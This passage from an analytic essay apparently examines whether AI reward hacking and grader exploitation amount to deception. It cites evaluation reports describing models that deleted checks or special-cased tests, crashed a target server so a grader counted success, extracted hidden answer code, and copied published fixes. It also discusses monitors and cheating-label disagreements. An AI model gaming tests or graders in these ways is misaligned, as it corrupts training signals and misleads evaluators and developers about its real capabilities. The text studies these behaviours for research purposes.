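During training, software runs the tests and adjusts the policy's weights automatically, and often nobody reads the individual results. If the lookup table passes and no developer sees the result, no developer forms a belief about it. On the rival view, the lookup table has not yet deceived anyone, although its pass has already made the policy more likely to write similar functions.

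The effect on training can be large because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* calls such an error "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". If a suite instead gave the wrong result at random in 10% of runs, a correct function would pass 90% of the time and an incorrect one 10%, so training would still strongly favour the correct one. But if the suite always accepts a particular lookup table, the table and a correct function both pass every time, so the reward does not favour the correct function.

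The deception may come later. A developer who sees that 90% of programs now pass might conclude that the model has learned to write working code. Lookup tables that passed weeks earlier would then have helped to cause her false belief. If she deletes the results without looking at them, they will never deceive her. (The Danish tax judgment's idea of systemic reliance could allow a designer's earlier reliance to take the place of a reader's, but only if the designer made the system rely on a statement of the relevant kind.)

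People can also know about an exploit in advance. Before training, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled solutions from its model and flagged those that passed the ordinary tests but failed a stricter set. If the policy later earns rewards with one of those programs, it exploits the suite without misleading the researchers. Wang and colleagues would not be misled either, because they planted the loopholes themselves.

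Suppose developers know that a certain kind of answer exploits their reward model, and they let training continue to see what happens. On the rival view, those answers deceive no one. On the view that internal estimates matter, the answers could still be putting the reward model into a false state, since what the developers know changes nothing inside the model.

### Exploited graders in developers' and evaluators' reports

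In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition does not require anyone to believe anything false.

In its past evaluation records, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five tasks in a benchmark of 498 software repairs with changes such as removing an existing check or adding special logic for the tests. In a security benchmark, several models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a target server but instead made the server unresponsive by overwhelming it. The grader only checked whether the server had stopped responding, and it had. CAISI writes that models managed to "fool the grading system" on some of these tasks,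 but the check was accurate, as with the sorting tests. The error would be to conclude from it that the model could exploit the flaw.

Code that passes unit tests through a shortcut is sometimes good code. *The Verification Horizon* reports that a model being trained to repair software learned shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. On average across three benchmarks, 28.57% of its attempts passed the tests and also triggered a monitor for such behaviour. When the developers penalized flagged behaviour, that figure fell to 0.56%, and the share that passed without being flagged rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The fall might partly reflect shortcuts that the monitor missed, although the developers kept updating it during training.

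A fix that a model copies from the internet may work perfectly. Passing the tests is then the correct result, and a reward model's high estimate of its quality would be accurate too. A developer would be deceived only about whether the model had worked out the fix itself, and an evaluator that examined just the code could not detect the copying.

How evaluators interpret such passes can change their conclusions enormously. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with the cheating runs:

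| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longer tasks. The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Anyone who trusted every success would have arrived at the highest figure, even though no grader held a false belief.

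Cases like these are good evidence that models exploit graders, but most of the graders are scripts or hand-written checks. Scripts and checks like these have no learned estimate of quality that could be false, so the cases cannot show whether exploiting a reward model is any different.

The cases also don't establish that the models meant to deceive anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, but it uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). When asked about their behaviour afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. This suggests that o3 could recognise the plan as unwanted, but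 not that it was trying to make anyone believe something false. METR adds that the agents openly described their strategies in their output, which is evidence against an intent to deceive the reader.

NIST's description of the CAISI evaluations sets aside the model's intention because a measurement's validity depends on what the evaluator intended. On a functional account of deception, the model's training history would matter instead. But METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations. Their cheating is therefore evidence of what earlier training reinforced, and an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether that included misleading a grader.

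The number of cases also depends on who labels them. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two LLM judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but on 25 deliberately difficult cases, each matched the human label in 19. The judges disagreed most on a task where they applied different thresholds for what counted as noise.

CAISI and AISI both describe their figures as lower bounds. Evaluators can report only the exploits they have noticed, so the published cases exclude any that misled everyone. Those would still be recorded as ordinary passes.
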